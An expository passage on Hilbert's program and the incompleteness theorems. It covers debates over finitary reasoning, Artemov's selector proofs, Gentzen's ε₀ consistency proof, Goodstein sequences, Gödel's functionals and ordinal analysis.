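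Neither Gödel nor Bernays had a particular method in mind. Bernays considered a rule that Hilbert had proposed in 1931, which allows "for all x, A(x)" as an axiom once a finitary argument has shown that A(n) is true for every numeral n. No program can decide which sentences are axioms under this rule, so the result is not a formal theory and Gödel's theorems do not apply to it. But using the rule to prove the consistency of PA would already require a finitary argument that no numeral codes a proof of 0 = 1 in PA.

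Gödel's later remarks support both answers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Did the Incompleteness Theorems Refute Hilbert's Program?*, he had informally convinced himself by 1933 that the program was refuted. He credited Alan Turing's 1937 analysis of computation, which made precise what a formal system is, with showing that his theorems were fully general. Yet the logician Gerald Sacks recalled Gödel claiming around 1961 that the theorems had left the program "very much alive".

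Whether step 2 holds depends on what finitary reasoning is. William Tait gave the most widely accepted answer in 1981, arguing that finitary reasoning is the minimum that any serious reasoning about numbers presupposes. On his account, a number is the form of a finite sequence, which one builds an item at a time. Primitive recursion defines functions by following this construction, so finitary reasoning is what PRA formalizes. Tait claimed only that there is no better ground from which to criticize such reasoning, not that it is absolutely secure. If he is right, step 2 holds, since PA is much stronger than PRA.

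One objection to Tait's thesis is historical. In his 1924 dissertation, Ackermann used induction along the ordinals up to ω^ω^ω, which goes beyond PRA, and Hilbert's circle accepted this as finitary. Zach finds it unclear whether its members noticed that the method was not primitive recursive, or would still have accepted it if they had. The objection does not affect step 2 when T is PA, because PA can justify this induction too.

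Other accounts set different limits on finitary reasoning. Charles Parsons emphasizes Hilbert's claim that finitary truths are given in intuition, and concludes that even exponentiation is not finitary. Georg Kreisel proposed a wider account in 1960, in which a finitist starts with PRA and extends it. If she proves that every instance A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on has a proof in PRA, she may add A(x) as an axiom, and she can then extend the new theory in the same way. Kreisel argued that the functions she can justify by repeating this are exactly those that PA proves to be defined for every input.

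Tait objected to Kreisel's first step. A finitist can accept each primitive recursive definition individually, but to trust PRA as a whole she must accept that *all* such definitions work. This requires either the general notion of a function, when functions are not finite objects, or a single procedure that evaluates every primitive recursive function. Such a procedure cannot itself be primitive recursive. Suppose it were, and let e(n, m) be the value it gives for the nth primitive recursive function at m. Then the function whose value at n is e(n, n) + 1 is also primitive recursive, so it is the kth such function for some k. Its value at k is therefore both e(k, k) and e(k, k) + 1, which is a contradiction.

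Even on Kreisel's account, finitary methods do not yield a consistency proof for PA. Anyone who rejects step 2 for PA must therefore count a stronger principle as finitary. Gerhard Gentzen did this in 1936, when he defended the induction up to the ordinal ε₀ in his own consistency proof as "indisputable". According to Zach, almost everyone has accepted since about 1934 that PA covers the methods that passed as finitary before Gödel. So step 2 is reasonably safe, though nobody can prove it because Hilbert's standard is vague.

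### Other formulas for consistency

Step 3 concerns the choice of a formula to express consistency. In a 1960 paper, Solomon Feferman pointed out that the first theorem does not depend on what the Gödel sentence means, because it shows only that T leaves some sentence undecided. The second theorem is that T cannot prove its own consistency, so it matters whether the unprovable formula expresses that consistency.

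Feferman showed how much can depend on the way one describes the axioms. His example builds on a result that Andrzej Mostowski published in 1952, that PA proves the consistency of each finite part of itself. PAₙ is the theory whose axioms are the first n axioms of PA, ordered by their codes. PA cannot define truth for all its formulas, but for any fixed limit on quantifier complexity, it can define truth for the formulas within that limit. In outline, PA can use such a *partial truth definition* to prove that the first n axioms are true, that the rules of logic preserve truth, and that 0 = 1 is not true. So for each n, PA proves Con(PAₙ). It does not prove the single sentence "for every n, PAₙ is consistent". Every proof in PA uses only finitely many axioms, so that sentence is equivalent to Con(PA).

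Now call an axiom of PA *safe* if it and all the axioms before it are jointly consistent. If PA is consistent, every axiom is safe, and by Mostowski's result PA proves this of each particular axiom. "Safe axiom" then correctly describes the axioms of PA. But PA proves that no contradiction follows from safe axioms, because any proof of 0 = 1 from them would use only finitely many. Since the last of these is safe, they are jointly consistent, so no such proof exists.

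This does not help Hilbert. PA does not prove that all its axioms are safe, so it does not prove that "safe axiom" and "axiom of PA" describe the same formulas. The definition of "safe" also refers to all possible proofs, while the usual definition of an axiom requires only a finite check of the formula itself. Feferman excluded definitions like that of "safe" in the same paper. The second theorem holds if the formula that defines the axioms has the form "there is a number such that…", where a calculation can check the rest.

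Michael Detlefsen raised a more philosophical doubt in 1986. The second theorem shows that a consistency formula is unprovable if its provability predicate satisfies the derivability conditions. To conclude that no adequate formula is provable, we also need to know that every adequate provability predicate satisfies these conditions. Detlefsen thought nobody had justified this, especially for D3, the condition that T proves □φ → □□φ. Rosser's predicate does not satisfy all the conditions, and it gives a provable consistency formula.

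Zach notes that Hilbert would probably not have accepted this. Someone who uses Rosser's notion of proof must also check, for each derivation, that no derivation with a smaller code leads to the opposite conclusion. Hilbert wanted to show that mathematicians could go on using the ordinary laws of logic without such a check.

### Artemov's proof of consistency

Since 2019 the logician Sergei Artemov has objected to step 3 in a different way. Artemov (2020), in *The Provability of Consistency*, argues that we should not express consistency by a single formula at all. Hilbert's claim was that any given array of formulas is not a proof of a contradiction. Artemov represents this as an infinite series of sentences:

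¬Prf(0, ⌜0 = 1⌝), ¬Prf(1, ⌜0 = 1⌝), ¬Prf(2, ⌜0 = 1⌝), …

Con(PA) implies each of these, but PA cannot derive Con(PA) from all of them together. The axioms of PA also hold in structures that contain infinite "numbers" besides the ordinary ones, and in some of these structures an infinite number satisfies the formula for "codes a proof of 0 = 1". Real proofs are finite, so Artemov regards such cases as irrelevant to consistency.

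In *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency*, Artemov (2024) then proposes that proving a whole series means giving a *selector proof*. This consists of a *selector*, which is a primitive recursive procedure that takes n and produces a PA proof of the nth sentence, and a *verifier*, which is a proof in PA that the selector always succeeds. Artemov points out that mathematicians already work this way when they prove something about all formulas. For example, complete induction is the principle that a property holds of every number if it holds of each number whenever it holds of all smaller ones. PA cannot state this for all properties in one sentence, so textbooks give a recipe that turns any formula into a proof of the principle for that formula.

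Artemov's selector for consistency uses Mostowski's method. Given a derivation D in PA, it bounds the complexity of the formulas in D and takes a partial truth definition that covers formulas up to that bound. It then works through D line by line, building a PA-proof that every line is true. Since PA also proves that 0 = 1 is not true, this yields a PA-proof that D does not end in 0 = 1. Artemov shows that PA can verify this procedure, and concludes that PA proves its own consistency.

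This does not contradict Gödel. PA proves that, for every x, *PA has a proof* that x is not a proof of 0 = 1. Deriving Con(PA) from this would require PA to prove that what it proves is true, which it cannot do in general.

Artemov's claim drew objections at once on the Foundations of Mathematics mailing list. In the posting *Forward*, the mathematician Timothy Chow (2019) thought that this kind of thing had long been known and compared it with Detlefsen's argument, which had not convinced him. Another critic joked that Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, would be finitarily provable by the same principle, since if it is true, a calculation proves each instance. In *Provability of Consistency*, Artemov (2019) replied that this does not follow, because a selector proof needs the verifier as well as a proof of each instance.

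*Notes on "Artemov Consistency"*, a posting from the same debate, accepted that this is a real difference but argued that Artemov's notion of consistency is very weak, comparable to Rosser's. Artemov (2019) replied that the posting had analysed the formula "for every n, T proves that n is not a proof of 0 = 1", which he had rejected as an account of consistency.

The criticism still applies to selector proofs, because a much simpler selector also meets the definition. Given n, this selector checks whether n codes a proof of 0 = 1. If n does not, the selector turns the calculation into a PA-proof of "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1". If n does, the selector adds a few lines to the coded proof to derive the same statement, since a contradiction implies everything. PA easily proves that this selector never fails. The same construction works for any formal theory that extends PA, even an inconsistent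 one, so the existence of a selector proof is no evidence of consistency.

Artemov's own selector is more informative, because its argument from partial truth definitions gives a reason why D contains no contradiction. But this reason will convince only someone who already accepts induction for formulas of any complexity, which Hilbert wanted to justify. Artemov does not claim otherwise. In his slides for the talk *The Provability of Consistency*, Artemov (2019) states that his subject is proofs that PA can formalize, not Hilbert's finitism.

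The method is also limited as a way to justify strong theories by weaker ones, as Hilbert wanted to do. PA + Con(PA) adds to PA only the statement that PA is consistent. Yet PA does not prove that PA can rule out each possible proof of a contradiction in this theory, a result that Artemov's 2020 paper reports and that Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire found independently. So PA has no selector proof, in Artemov's sense, that PA + Con(PA) is consistent.

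Later work has clarified what the second theorem excludes. *Properties of Selector Proofs* (Gadsby 2025) studies selector proofs as a technical tool, without judging whether Artemov's shows that PA proves its own consistency. *Non-Compact Proofs* (Artemov 2025) calls a selector proof *compact* if PA can verify that all the proofs it produces use axioms from one finite part of PA. Gadsby observed that if the series F(0), F(1), F(2) and so on has a compact selector proof, then PA proves the single sentence "for all x, F(x)". The second theorem therefore rules out any compact selector proof of PA's consistency. Artemov's proof is not compact, because it needs more and more induction axioms as the derivations become more complex. Artemov also shows that selector proofs add no new theorems to PA. These results hold whether or not one agrees that he has proved PA consistent.

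### Theories too weak for the theorem

Step 5 requires T to contain enough arithmetic for the second theorem to apply, but very little is enough. Pavel Pudlák showed in the 1980s that no consistent formal theory proves its own consistency if it includes a few basic laws of successor, addition and multiplication, even without induction. These laws include the assumption that the operations always have a result, and the theorem does not apply to some weaker theories that drop this assumption.

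Dan Willard constructed consistent theories of arithmetic that have their own consistency as an axiom. They treat multiplication as a relation between three numbers and do not prove that every two numbers have a product. This blocks Gödel's argument because a proof that a proof exists has a much larger code than the original, and these theories do not guarantee that such large numbers exist. In 2019 Fedor Pakhomov described a weak set theory that proves its own consistency without having it as an axiom. It proves of each particular finite set that the set exists, but any finite selection of its axioms holds in some finite model, so it cannot prove that every number has a successor.

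These theories prove less than PRA does about operations on numbers, and a finitist already accepts that one can always add another stroke to a numeral. Proving their consistency does nothing to justify classical mathematics.

### Kripke's refutation from within

Saul Kripke (2021) thought that Hilbert's school could have foreseen the failure from its own method. *The Collapse of the Hilbert Program* starts from the ε-substitution method, which was supposed to replace every ε-term in a proof with a numeral so that each line becomes a true calculation. If this works for a theory S, it shows more than that S is consistent. Whenever S proves "there is a y such that A(y)", where a calculation can check A, the substitution finds a particular number n for which S proves A(n).

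The same applies to statements of the form "for every x there is a y such that A(x, y)", which logicians call Π₂ statements. If S proves one of these, then for each number m there should be a number n such that S proves A(m, n). But this claim is about all proofs and numbers, and it asserts that there is a further proof for each of them. It is therefore itself a Π₂ statement. Kripke considers the special case in which m is the code of the proof we started with:

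K is the statement that for every x, if x codes a proof of a Π₂ statement "for every x there is a y such that A(x, y)", then some y codes a proof of A(x, n) for some n.

K has the form "for every x there is a y such that B(x, y)", where a calculation can check B(x, y). Suppose that S is Σ₁-sound and proves K.

1. Let p be the code of a proof of K. Since K is itself a Π₂ statement, K applied to p implies that some number codes a proof of B(p, n) for some n. Let q be the smallest such number.
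2. S is sound for calculations, so B(p, n) is true for the n in that proof. This means that n codes a proof of B(p, n′) for some n′.
3. The proof with the code q contains the numeral for n, so n is smaller than q. But q was the smallest number that codes a proof of this kind, which is a contradiction.

S therefore cannot prove K, although K is true. Kripke does not need the diagonal lemma or Con(S), so his argument avoids the dispute over step 3. It still assumes step 2, that S can formalize the reasoning Hilbert's method requires, and it also assumes Σ₁-soundness. To state K, Kripke needs Gödel's coding of proofs as numbers, which Hilbert's school did not have. The argument also bears on Artemov's claim that the second theorem does not exclude the ε-substitution method because the method does not aim at Con(PA). Artemov's 2024 paper notes Kripke's conclusion that the method could not have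 succeeded within PA anyway.

### Does the first theorem already suffice?

Craig Smoryński, following Kreisel, argued in 1977 that the first incompleteness theorem is enough to defeat the program. Let S be a theory of finitary mathematics, and let T be a larger theory of ideal mathematics. S does not prove its Gödel sentence G, which is a general finitary statement about numbers. But T proves that S is consistent, and therefore proves G. So T is not conservative over S, because it proves a finitary statement that S does not.

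Detlefsen answered that an instrumentalist need not require conservativity, only that ideal mathematics not *conflict* with finitary mathematics. A proof of G in T creates no such conflict, since G is true. He also doubted that every part of ideal mathematics needs a justification, because a proof is useless as an instrument if it is too long for anyone to follow or longer than a finitary proof of the same result. On his view, only the remainder, which he called the "Hilbertian residue", needs a consistency proof, and this residue may be too weak for Gödel's theorems to apply.

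The first reply works if conservativity is an extra demand on Hilbert's program. Zach notes that Hilbert never clearly demanded it for general statements. But Hilbert's argument about Fermat's last theorem implies that a finitary consistency proof would give conservativity for such statements anyway. If there were a finitary proof that T is consistent, a proof of G in T would yield a finitary proof of G, and S would have to contain it. But S does not prove G, so there is no finitary consistency proof for T, whether or not Hilbert aimed at conservativity. If finitary reasoning is PRA, T can be PA, since PA proves that PRA is consistent. This argument again assumes that some formal theory S captures all finitary reasoning.

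The idea of a residue is harder to assess. The best support for it would be a useful part of ideal mathematics to which Gödel's theorems don't apply. However, the theorems seem to apply to the useful parts too. For example, some proofs are enormously shorter in the theory IΣ₁ than in PRA, but the second theorem applies to IΣ₁.

### What Hilbert wanted the proof for

Franks (2005), in *David Hilbert's Naturalism*, argues that Hilbert did not doubt the consistency of mathematics, although the usual account treats the consistency proof he sought as a way to remove such doubt. In his 1921 Hamburg lectures, Hilbert said that all mathematical experience supported the consistency of the concept of a set of integers, and he accused Weyl of "seeing ghosts". Franks concludes that Hilbert wanted to show that mathematics is *autonomous*, meaning that mathematicians can answer questions about the reliability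 of their methods using mathematics alone, without taking sides in philosophy.

On this reading, formalism and finitism are rules of method. The investigator treats formulas only as signs so that no assumptions about their meaning enter the proof, and she uses only elementary reasoning so that she does not presuppose the methods she is evaluating. It would be welcome if Brouwer and Weyl also accepted this reasoning, but the program would not fail if it needed somewhat stronger reasoning. A consistency proof for PA by mathematical methods that are not strictly finitary would still be progress.

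Franks's reading fits Hilbert's confidence better than the usual reading does, though Hilbert also wrote in 1931 that mathematics must not rest on faith, however strong. Gödel's theorem still limits the autonomy of mathematics. Mathematicians can study a theory's consistency mathematically, but any proof of it must use some principle that the theory lacks, and a sceptic can ask for a justification of that principle.

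Hilbert wanted a finitary consistency proof for all of classical mathematics. The second incompleteness theorem rules this out unless finitary reasoning extends much further than any of the accounts by Tait, Parsons and Kreisel allow. The first theorem alone refutes his hope that the axioms of number theory are complete. Two weaker aims remain open. One, which Gentzen began to pursue in the mid-1930s, is to prove strong theories consistent by methods that go beyond the finitary but are still constructive. The other, which Kreisel proposed and Feferman developed, is to keep to finitary methods and justify only part of mathematics.

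## How can arithmetic still be proved consistent?

PA has a short consistency proof in set theory. The natural numbers satisfy every axiom of PA, and the rules of logic derive only truths from truths, so PA does not prove 0 = 1. Chow (2018), in *The Consistency of Arithmetic*, considers this proof as rigorous as any other in mathematics. But the proof assumes that every formula of arithmetic is definitely true or false, however many quantifiers it contains, and someone who doubts PA is likely to doubt this too.

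In 1936 the German logician Gerhard Gentzen published a proof without this assumption. He described a procedure that turns any proof of a contradiction in PA into a simpler one, so if such a proof existed, it could be simplified forever. Gentzen measured the complexity of proofs by ordinals below ε₀, and each simplification lowers the ordinal. These ordinals cannot decrease forever, so no such proof exists. The rest of the argument is finitary, but logicians still disagree about whether the claim that the ordinals cannot decrease forever is finitary too.

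### Ordinals up to ε₀

Ackermann had argued in his dissertation that pairs of numbers (n, m) cannot keep shrinking forever. Ordinals give the positions of these pairs when they are lined up in order. The pairs (0, 0), (0, 1), (0, 2) and so on have positions 0, 1, 2, …, and (1, 0) comes after all of them at position ω, the first ordinal after all the natural numbers. Then (1, 1) is at ω + 1, (1, 2) is at ω + 2, and later (2, 0) is at ω·2. In general, (n, m) is at ω·n + m. As Zach explains in *Hilbert's Program and Infinity* (2026), the line of all pairs has length ω², the line of all triples has length ω³, and finite sequences of any length give ω^ω. The exponents can grow in the same way, and ε₀ is the least ordinal above all the towers ω, ω^ω, ω^ω^ω and so on.

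Every ordinal below ε₀ except 0 has exactly one expression of the form

ω^a·k + ω^b·l + …

with finitely many terms, positive whole numbers k, l, … as coefficients, and exponents a > b > … that have the same form. Since ω⁰ is 1, the last term may be an ordinary number, as in ω^(ω + 1)·2 + ω³ + 7. To compare two ordinals, one reads both expressions from the left until they differ. The larger exponent decides, or the larger coefficient if the exponents are equal, and if one expression simply stops earlier, it is the smaller. So ω^ω is larger than ω²·2 + ω·2 + 2, because the exponent ω is larger than 2.

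These expressions are finite strings, and a program can compare any two of them. Chow avoids the symbol ω by using nested lists. The empty list `[ ]` is 0, and any other list is the sum of the powers of ω whose exponents are its items. So `[[ ]]` is ω⁰, or 1, `[[ ], [ ]]` is 2, and `[[[ ]]]` is ω. Working with these lists doesn't require believing in infinite objects.

### Why a descending sequence ends

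In 1944 the English logician Reuben Goodstein described sequences of numbers that show how ordinals descend. The sequence that starts from 4 begins with 4 written as 2². Replacing every 2 with 3 and subtracting 1 gives 3³ − 1 = 26. In powers of 3, 26 is 3²·2 + 3·2 + 2, and replacing every 3 with 4 and subtracting 1 gives 41. The sequence continues in this way, with the base rising by one each time. Exponents must also be written in the current base, so 16 in base 2 is 2^(2^2). Replacing the base with ω turns each number into an ordinal.

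| Base | Number | In this base | Ordinal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2² | ω^ω |
| 3 | 26 | 3²·2 + 3·2 + 2 | ω²·2 + ω·2 + 2 |
| 4 | 41 | 4²·2 + 4·2 + 1 | ω²·2 + ω·2 + 1 |
| 5 | 60 | 5²·2 + 5·2 | ω²·2 + ω·2 |
| 6 | 83 | 6²·2 + 6 + 5 | ω²·2 + ω + 5 |
| 7 | 109 | 7²·2 + 7 + 4 | ω²·2 + ω + 4 |

The ordinal falls at every step, even while the numbers grow. Changing the base does not affect the ordinal, because ω replaces the base, but subtracting 1 lowers it. After 60, the base change gives 6²·2 + 6·2, which has no constant term, so subtracting 1 turns one of the two 6s into a 5, and the ordinal falls from ω²·2 + ω·2 to ω²·2 + ω + 5. At base 24 the number is 1151 and the ordinal drops from ω²·2 to ω² + ω·23 + 23. The later coefficients are now large, but the leading coefficient has dropped from 2 to 1 and cannot rise again. The numbers keep growing until the base reaches 3·2^402,653,209. They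 then stay constant for a long time, and finally fall by 1 at each step until they reach 0.

The sequence must reach 0 because ordinals below ε₀ cannot descend forever. A sequence of natural numbers that starts at n can fall at most n times, so the claim holds below ω. Now suppose we have proved the claim below one tower, say ω^ω, and consider a descending sequence below the next, ω^ω^ω.

1. The leading exponents are ordinals below ω^ω, and they never increase. By assumption they can decrease only finitely often, so from some point on they all equal some b.
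2. After that point the coefficient of ω^b never increases. It is a whole number, so it too becomes constant.
3. What remains of the expression must now do all the decreasing, and its leading exponent is smaller than b. Steps 1 and 2 apply to this remainder and yield a constant exponent c < b, then d < c, and so on.
4. If the original sequence never ended, then b > c > d > … would be an infinite descending sequence below ω^ω, which contradicts the assumption.

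The same argument leads from each tower to the next, and every ordinal below ε₀ lies below some tower. Goodstein's theorem, that every Goodstein sequence reaches 0, follows immediately.

### Gentzen's proof

Gentzen designed a new kind of formal system to make consistency proofs easier. Its lines are *sequents*, such as

A, B ⇒ C, D

which means that if A and B both hold, then at least one of C and D holds. If nothing stands on the right, the formulas on the left cannot all hold. The empty sequent, an arrow with nothing on either side, is therefore a contradiction.

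Most rules build formulas up. For example, from A(5) ⇒ C one may infer ∀x A(x) ⇒ C, where ∀x means "for every x", because whatever follows from one case follows from the general statement. The *cut rule* instead removes a formula D, inferring ⇒ C from ⇒ D and D ⇒ C. Mathematicians do this whenever they prove a lemma and then use it. In pure logic, cut is the only rule that can remove a formula altogether, so a proof without cuts never ends in the empty sequent. Gentzen's *cut-elimination theorem* shows how to transform any proof in pure logic into a proof of the same sequent without cuts. According to Peckhaus (1998), in *Gentzen, Gerhard Karl Erich (1909–45)*, this already gives the consistency of logic and of arithmetic without full induction.

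Suppose that a proof derives ⇒ ∀x A(x) from ⇒ A(a), where a is a variable about which the proof assumes nothing. Suppose it also derives ∀x A(x) ⇒ C from A(5) ⇒ C, and then uses a cut to obtain ⇒ C. Replacing a with 5 throughout the proof of ⇒ A(a) gives a proof of ⇒ A(5), which we can cut directly against A(5) ⇒ C. This step no longer uses the general lemma ∀x A(x), and the new cut is on a formula with one quantifier fewer.

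PA also has an induction rule, which infers A(0) ⇒ A(t), for any term t, from A(a) ⇒ A(a + 1). If t contains a variable, no cut on A(t) can be simplified past this rule. But the empty sequent contains no variables, and in the final part of a proof of it, one can replace any leftover variables with 0. The term t then has a definite value, say 3. Gentzen's reduction step replaces the induction with three copies of the proof of its premise, for A(0) ⇒ A(1), A(1) ⇒ A(2) and A(2) ⇒ A(3), and joins them with two cuts.

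Both kinds of step can make a proof longer, so its length can't measure progress. In the 1938 version of his consistency proof, Gentzen gave each proof in arithmetic an ordinal built up from the ordinals of its parts. For a cut, he added the ordinals of the two proofs that it joins. If the cut formula is more complex than the ones further down, he then raised ω to the power of this sum, once for each extra level of complexity. An induction gets a power of ω one higher than the leading power in its premise's ordinal. For example, if the premise has ω²·5 + 3, the induction has ω³. This is larger than the sum of any finite number of copies of ω²·5 + 3, so the ordinal falls when copies of the premise's proof replace the induction, whatever the value of t.

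Reducing a cut may also require copying, because the proof may use the lemma several times. Gentzen's step replaces a part that has ordinal ω^α with two slightly simpler versions, which have ordinals ω^β and ω^γ, where β and γ are smaller than α. The sum ω^β + ω^γ is still less than ω^α. Taking sums and powers of ω finitely many times never reaches ε₀, so every proof in PA has an ordinal below ε₀.

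Rathjen (2014) summarizes this result in *Goodstein's theorem revisited* by saying that there is a primitive recursive procedure R such that if D proves the empty sequent, then R(D) also proves the empty sequent and has a smaller ordinal. A single proof D of a contradiction would therefore yield an infinite sequence D, R(D), R(R(D)), ... whose ordinals keep decreasing. No infinite decreasing sequence of ordinals exists, so PA is consistent.

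Gentzen had submitted an earlier version, without ordinals, to *Mathematische Annalen* in August 1935. Chow explains the idea behind it as a game. The board holds a finite number of sentences, and the player tries to get a true equation or inequality between particular numbers onto it. For an "or" or "there is" sentence, the player adds one of its instances to the board. For an "and" or "for all" sentence, an adversary chooses the instance, which replaces the sentence. Gentzen showed how to turn a proof in PA into a winning strategy for the sentence it proves. There is no winning strategy for 0 = 1, so PA does not prove it.

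Gentzen withdrew this version in December, after critics objected that it relied on Brouwer's Fan Theorem, a principle about trees with finitely many branches at each point. The theorem does not apply to his proof, because the adversary may choose any of infinitely many numerals. William Tait's *Gentzen's Original Consistency Proof and the Bar Theorem* calls the objection "transparently false" but still finds Gentzen's argument invalid from a constructive standpoint. *Lorenzen's proof of consistency for elementary number theory* (2020) describes a letter of 11 December 1935 in which Gentzen told Bernays that his proof was "not satisfactory". He announced a new one, which assigns an ordinal to each derivation and uses induction on these ordinals.

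### What the proof assumes

Rathjen states the result exactly. Let PRWO(ε₀) be the statement that no primitive recursive sequence of ordinals below ε₀ descends forever. The assignment of ordinals and the procedure R are both primitive recursive, and PRA can verify that the ordinals fall. So PRA proves

PRWO(ε₀) → Con(PA).

The same assumption can be stated as *quantifier-free induction up to ε₀*. Let A be a property that a calculation can check. Suppose that whenever A fails for an ordinal, a calculation finds a smaller ordinal for which A also fails. Then A holds for every ordinal below ε₀, because a single failure would lead to an endless descending sequence of ordinals.

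PA contains PRA, so PA also proves that PRWO(ε₀) implies Con(PA). If PA proved PRWO(ε₀), it would prove its own consistency, which the second incompleteness theorem rules out. But Gentzen showed in 1943 that PA proves induction up to each ordinal below ε₀. He used a device that Anton Freund calls the "jump" in the lecture notes *Unprovability in Mathematics* (2021). For a property φ that holds of an ordinal whenever it holds of all smaller ones, the jump φ′(α) is the statement that, for every β, if φ holds of everything below β, it holds of everything below β + ω^α.

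The jump also passes from smaller ordinals to larger ones:

- For α = 0, it says that one can take a single step beyond β, which is what we assumed about φ.
- To get from α to α + 1, one adds ω^α again and again, and ordinary induction on the number of additions shows that φ holds of everything below β + ω^(α + 1).
- If α has no immediate predecessor, then anything below β + ω^α is already below β + ω^δ for some smaller δ, so there is nothing new to prove.

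Ordinary induction for φ′ therefore gives φ for everything below ω^ω. Induction up to ω^ω for φ′ gives φ for everything below ω^ω^ω, and so on for higher towers of ω. Each step adds quantifiers, so higher towers require induction for more complex formulas. A proof in PA has finitely many lines, so the complexity of its formulas is bounded. PA can therefore prove induction up to any one tower, but no single proof covers all of them. Similarly, PA proves the consistency of each finite part of itself but not of the whole.

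### Goodstein's unproved theorem

Goodstein almost found the first purely arithmetical example of a theorem that PA cannot prove. Rathjen, drawing on letters that Jan von Plato found in the archives, reports that Goodstein submitted his paper in 1942 under the title "A note on Gentzen's theorem". It proved that sequences in which the base may rise by any amount at each step all end if and only if no sequence of ordinals below ε₀ descends forever. The manuscript also claimed that number theory cannot prove that these sequences all end. Bernays, the referee, pointed out that a statement about all such sequences cannot be expressed in PA, which has no variables for sequences, and Goodstein deleted the claim. He could have kept it for primitive recursive sequences, since PA can express statements about these and Gentzen's proof needs only these.

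In 1982 Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris proved that PA cannot prove Goodstein's theorem, even for the simple sequences in which the base rises by one each time. They used infinite structures that satisfy the axioms of PA. Rathjen gives a proof that he thinks was within reach in the 1940s or 1950s. If there were an infinite descending primitive recursive sequence of ordinals below ε₀, one could slow it down by inserting further ordinals until the coefficients in the nth ordinal were at most n + 1. Replacing ω with n + 2 in the nth ordinal would then give a positive number no larger than the nth term of a certain simple Goodstein sequence, so that Goodstein sequence would never reach 0. PA can prove each of these steps, so if it proved that all simple Goodstein sequences end, it would also prove PRWO(ε₀) and therefore Con(PA).

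For each particular starting number, PA proves that the sequence ends, but it cannot prove the general statement that every such sequence ends. For example, the sequence that starts at 4 begins with the ordinal ω^ω, and PA proves induction up to that ordinal.

### Gödel's functionals

In 1958, in the journal *Dialectica*, Gödel published another consistency proof, which uses functions in place of ordinals. It begins with a result that he and Gentzen had proved independently, that PA is consistent if the corresponding theory without excluded middle is. Gödel then translated statements with quantifiers into statements about calculable functions. For example, "for every x there is a y with A(x, y)" becomes "there is a function f such that A(x, f(x)) for every x".

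Translating an implication requires functions that take other functions as inputs, which Gödel called functionals. Consider "if for every x there is a y with A(x, y), then for every u there is a v with B(u, v)". Its translation is the statement that two functionals, G and X, exist with the following property. Given a number u and a function f that gives a candidate y for each x, G produces a candidate for v and X produces one particular x. If f gives a correct y for this x, then G's candidate is correct. More complicated statements need functionals of functionals, continuing through all the finite levels.

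Gödel's theory of these functionals, called T, has no quantifiers. It defines functionals by primitive recursion, but the values may themselves be functions. For example, let f₀(n) = n + 1, and let f_{k + 1}(n) be the result of applying f_k n times, starting from n. Then f₁(n) = 2n and f₂(n) = n·2ⁿ. For every primitive recursive function g of one variable, there is some k such that g(n) < f_k(n) for all n ≥ 2, so the function whose value at n is f_n(n) is not primitive recursive. T can still define it, because the map from k to f_k is given by a primitive recursion whose values are functions.

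If PA proves a sentence, Gödel's theory T proves its translation. The translation of 0 = 1 is 0 = 1, so PA is consistent if T is. One must still accept that every calculation with these functionals ends. PA can prove this for each functional separately, but not for all of them in one sentence. According to *Logic in Mathematics and Computer Science* (2024), researchers in *proof mining*, who extract algorithms and numerical bounds from ordinary mathematical proofs, usually build on interpretations like Gödel's rather than proofs like Gentzen's.

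### What the ordinal of a theory measures

Gentzen's work led to *ordinal analysis*, which measures the strength of a formal theory by assigning it an ordinal. The *proof-theoretic ordinal* of a theory T is, roughly, the least α for which PRA with quantifier-free induction up to α proves that T is consistent. Another common definition is the least ordinal that T cannot prove to be free of infinite descent. Freund notes that the definitions in use often agree, but not always, and thinks the differences do not matter for concrete applications.

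The definitions also depend on how one writes the ordinals, as Georg Kreisel stressed. One can order the natural numbers in the usual way up to the first code of a proof of 0 = 1 in PA, if there is one, and in reverse order after it. If PA is consistent, this is the usual order, with length ω. But the claim that it has no infinite descent implies Con(PA), since the reversed part would descend forever if PA were inconsistent. Ordinal analysis therefore relies on natural notations, such as the sums of powers above, but no one has found a general definition of "natural".

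With such notations, PRA and IΣ₁ both have the ordinal ω^ω. Allowing induction for formulas with one more alternation of quantifiers than in IΣ₁ raises the ordinal to ω^ω^ω. Each further alternation adds another ω to the tower, and PA, which allows induction for formulas with any number of alternations, has the ordinal ε₀.

*The art of ordinal analysis*, by Rathjen, emphasizes that the ordinal measures computational power as well as consistency. The link to computation comes from continuing the functions f_k along the ordinals. After all the finite k comes f_ω, with f_ω(n) = f_n(n), then f_{ω + 1}, which repeats f_ω just as f_{k + 1} repeats f_k, and so on. PA proves that a program halts on every input only if, for all large enough inputs, its running time stays below some f_α with α < ε₀. As the starting number increases, the length of Goodstein's sequences grows faster than every such f_α.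 The sequence that starts at 4 has exactly f₃(3) − 2 terms, or 3·2^402,653,211 − 2, a number with more than 121 million digits. A program that follows each Goodstein sequence to its end always halts, but it runs too long for PA to prove this.

In the 1960s Solomon Feferman and Kurt Schütte found that Γ₀ is the ordinal of *predicative* mathematics, which defines a set of numbers only in terms of sets it already has. The definition of Γ₀ starts with the function that takes α to ω^α. The ordinals with ω^α = α are ε₀, ε₁, ε₂ and so on, and the next function lists them. The one after that lists the ordinals α with ε_α = α, and the sequence continues in this way, with the functions numbered by ordinals. Γ₀ is the first ordinal α that equals the value at 0 of function number α, so this method of naming ordinals never reaches it from below.

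Second-order arithmetic, which has variables for sets of numbers as well as for numbers, is far stronger than first-order arithmetic. It lets one define a set by a formula that refers to all sets, including the one being defined. Gentzen's method of reducing cuts fails here. When a proof applies a lemma about all sets to one particular set, the definition of that set may contain more quantifiers over sets than the lemma does, and the new cut is then more complex than the old one.

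Proof theorists have long known how to analyse theories that restrict such definitions. Rathjen and Toshiyasu Arai extended the analysis to theories that allow definitions of the form "for every set X there is a set Y". According to *The behavior of higher proof theory I* (2024), the current analysis of these theories relies on stable ordinals, which come from set theory. For full second-order arithmetic, Arai's *An ordinal analysis of Π_N-Collection* (2023) analyses a series of set theories and uses the results to characterise the arithmetical theorems of second-order arithmetic in terms of induction along an explicit system of notations.

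Henry Towsner's *Proofs that Modify Proofs* (2024) applies cut elimination directly to second-order arithmetic. Gentzen attached ordinals to proofs, while Towsner also uses higher-order bounds, which transform one bound into another. He describes the analysis as incomplete. Working in a strong theory, he proves that suitable ordinals exist without calculating them, and he leaves a notation system for a future version. The result shows that cut elimination succeeds, but it does not yet reduce second-order arithmetic to a principle that one can write down and examine, as Gentzen's work did for PA.

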